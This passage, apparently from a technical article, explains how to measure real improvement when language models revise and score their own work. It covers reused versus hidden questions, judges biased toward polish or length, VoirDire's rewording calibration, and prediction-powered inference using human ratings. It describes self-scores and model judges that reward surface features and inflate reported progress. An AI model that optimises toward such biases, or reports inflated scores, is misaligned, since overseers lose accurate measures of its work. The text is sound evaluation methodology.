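Unaided revision did help here, mostly in the first round, but the model could compare its work with the code, which most self-refinement doesn't allow. Reusing the same questions gave the best final result, but agreement averaged 3.7 points higher on those questions than on the hidden ones. With new questions each time, the difference was 0.1 points. Reporting the score on the reused questions would therefore have somewhat overstated the progress.

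Fidelity didn't change in the last round because the revision repaired 21 answers and spoiled 21 others, so 105 of the 911 questions still failed. Using the same questions in each round revealed these offsetting changes, since the answers to each question could be compared.

Most of the rise remains when other models do the judging. Opus had written the questions, revised the descriptions and judged the answers, so Erata and colleagues had two other models judge the same descriptions, using 785 of the questions. After three revisions, the gain was 31.6 points with Opus as judge, 25.5 with Qwen and 27.3 with GPT-OSS.

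But the judge's accuracy also changed during the loop. An expert found that 93 of 120 verdicts on the original descriptions were correct, compared with 109 of 120 on the final ones. If these samples are representative, the judge's error rate fell from 22.5% to 9.2%. Depending on the direction of the errors, true agreement could have been anywhere from 36% to 81% at the start and from 79% to 98% at the end. The errors very probably went in both directions, so a large real gain remains likely, but its size depends on how many went each way. An error rate measured only at the start or only at the end would have been wrong for the other.

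Hidden questions also measure only the topics they cover. Three specialists reviewed 24 probes from later runs and dismissed eight as technical noise. Nobody independently assessed a complete revised description.

### Using rewordings to calibrate judges

For an essay there is no code from which to take the answers. Developers often turn to a panel of models instead and trust what they agree on. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that under a simple model of scoring, agreement can't show whether a panel is following quality or polish. They write the judges' scores for a text as

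$$x = u\,q + v\,c$$

where $q$ is quality, $c$ is a surface feature such as polish, and $u$ and $v$ list how strongly each judge responds to each. The two are independent and vary equally.

Suppose there are only two judges, and A's scores depend only on an essay's quality while B's depend only on its polish. The pattern of scores would be the same if the judges' roles were reversed, so no number of scored essays could show which judge to trust. Rewording an essay to change its polish but not its quality would show this, because only B's score would change.

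VoirDire applies this to larger panels of judges. Software or a model alters texts in ways meant to preserve their quality, for example by adding formatting or cutting redundant words. The judges score both versions, and the differences show which combinations of scores change with surface features. VoirDire then shrinks those combinations and gives less weight to judges whose scores move with them. In most of the panels, judges whose scores changed more after rewording also agreed less with the true ratings.

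Shin and Sala tested panels of 11 or 20 small models on 12 datasets, using 32 pairs of texts for each kind of alteration. VoirDire did better than the strongest existing method on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the six with numerical scores, it cut the average error by 7.4%, and by 26.8% in the best case. On the other six, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Most of these gains are modest. The method also still needs some examples with known answers to choose the alterations and settings.

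Nobody has tested VoirDire on a revision loop, and part of it can't work with a single judge. With one judge there are no weights to shift, and the correction multiplies every score by the same number, so the order of the versions stays the same. The paired scores would still help measure how much wording affects the score. If revisions raise a model's score by 5 points on average and mere rewordings raise it by 4, most of the apparent improvement could come from wording. This assumes that the rewordings don't change quality, which Shin and Sala acknowledge is difficult to guarantee.

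### Correcting an average with human ratings

Once a developer has human ratings for a random sample of drafts, they can correct the average self-score of all the others. Suppose that a model has scored $N$ drafts and people have rated $n$ of them on the same scale. With $s$ for self-scores and $h$ for human ratings, the corrected average is

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - h_j)$$

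If the average self-score is 82 and the average gap on 100 rated drafts is 14 points, the estimate is 68. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of their average is $15/\sqrt{100}$, or 1.5, so the 95% interval is about 65 to 71. This assumes $N$ is much larger than 100, so that the average self-score adds almost no uncertainty.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for any field with a few careful measurements and many easily made predictions, and demonstrated it on data from astronomy, proteomics and the census, among others. The method makes no assumption about how the predictions are made, so it works even for a badly biased model. But it corrects only the average, not the score of any single draft. With gaps that vary this much, a draft that scores 82 could easily deserve 55 or 80.

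Subtracting 14 from every score and then treating the results as human ratings would give the same estimate but make it look far too precise. With 2,000 drafts and self-scores that have a standard deviation of 10, the estimate would appear to be 68, give or take 0.4. The true uncertainty is still about 3 points, because all 2,000 corrections come from the same 100 ratings.

How much the self-scores add depends on how well they follow the human ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the 100 ratings alone would give an interval of about 4 points either way, so the self-scores have narrowed it from 4 to 3. If the model gave every draft an 82, the gaps would vary exactly as much as the ratings, and the self-scores would add nothing. A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) therefore weights the model's scores by their usefulness:

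$$\hat q_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{all}} - \bar s_{\text{rated}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average human rating, and the bracket compares the average self-score of all drafts with that of the rated ones. A weight $\lambda$ of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the self-scores. The method sets the weight from the data.

Several groups have since applied the idea to model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out when it is more precise than corrections based on a judge's error rates. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search rankings and includes a check against a live product experiment. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a different statistical model and, with samples of 20 to 320 human ratings, reports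 consistent improvements over raw judge scores. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the error that such a correction could remove.

The most practical guidance comes from Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. He recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition under comparison, and his software refuses to work with fewer than 15. The gain is often small. If people rate 30 of 300 items and the squared correlation between judge and people is 0.4, the judge's scores make the 30 ratings as informative as

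$$\frac{30}{1 - 0.4\,(1 - 30/300)} \approx 47$$

Below a squared correlation of about 0.2, Arawjo considers the judge not worth using.

The developer has to choose the rated drafts at random. Rating only the highest-scoring drafts would measure the gap between the AI's scores and the human ratings where luck has made it largest. The developer also can't use the same ratings to adjust the scoring prompt, because the prompt would then fit those drafts better than the rest and the measured gap would be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same point about predictions in general. In a revision loop, the human ratings therefore must not reach the writer or the grader as feedback.

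### Measuring the gap in every round

A gap measured on first drafts can't correct the scores of later versions, because revision can change the gap itself. In this made-up example, the quality of the work never changes:

| | Average self-score | Measured gap | Corrected with its own gap | Corrected with the first gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 74 | 6 | 68 | 68 |
| Fourth revisions | 82 | 14 | 68 | 76 |

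A developer who reused the first gap would report an improvement of 8 points when there was none, even though the ratings of the first drafts were sound. Collecting more of those ratings could make the reported uncertainty arbitrarily small, but it would not remove the error.

The error can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo simulated a change of instructions that made text shorter and better, scored by a judge that favours long text. The true gain was 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's average fell by 0.08. Fifteen human ratings under each set of instructions gave a corrected gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's overall agreement with the human ratings was high, at 0.83 where 1 is perfect, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the bias. In a revision loop, the same bias would make a round of good cuts appear to bring no improvement.

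Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can even put the wrong model ahead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' accuracy on biology questions, with Mistral Large judging each answer right or wrong. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, and the 95% interval still had Gemma behind at both ends. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them, so error rates from one model didn't fit the other.

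PPI++, using separate human-checked answers for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler concludes that no correction can be trusted much when a judge is this poor. He compared two models, but the CardDemo verdicts show that a judge's accuracy can also differ between rounds of revision.

Measuring the gap in each round takes fewer ratings if people rate versions of the same pieces of work every time. If they rate 100 separate drafts in each of two rounds and the gaps vary as before, the difference between the rounds has an interval of about 4 points either way. A model that overrates one version of an essay will probably overrate the next by a similar amount, so rating both versions can narrow the interval. If the change in the gap between versions has a standard deviation of 8 points, rating both versions of 100 essays gives an interval of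 about 1.6 points either way. Rating both versions of 30 essays, which takes 60 ratings, gives about 3. The raters shouldn't know which version is which, because people may expect progress too.
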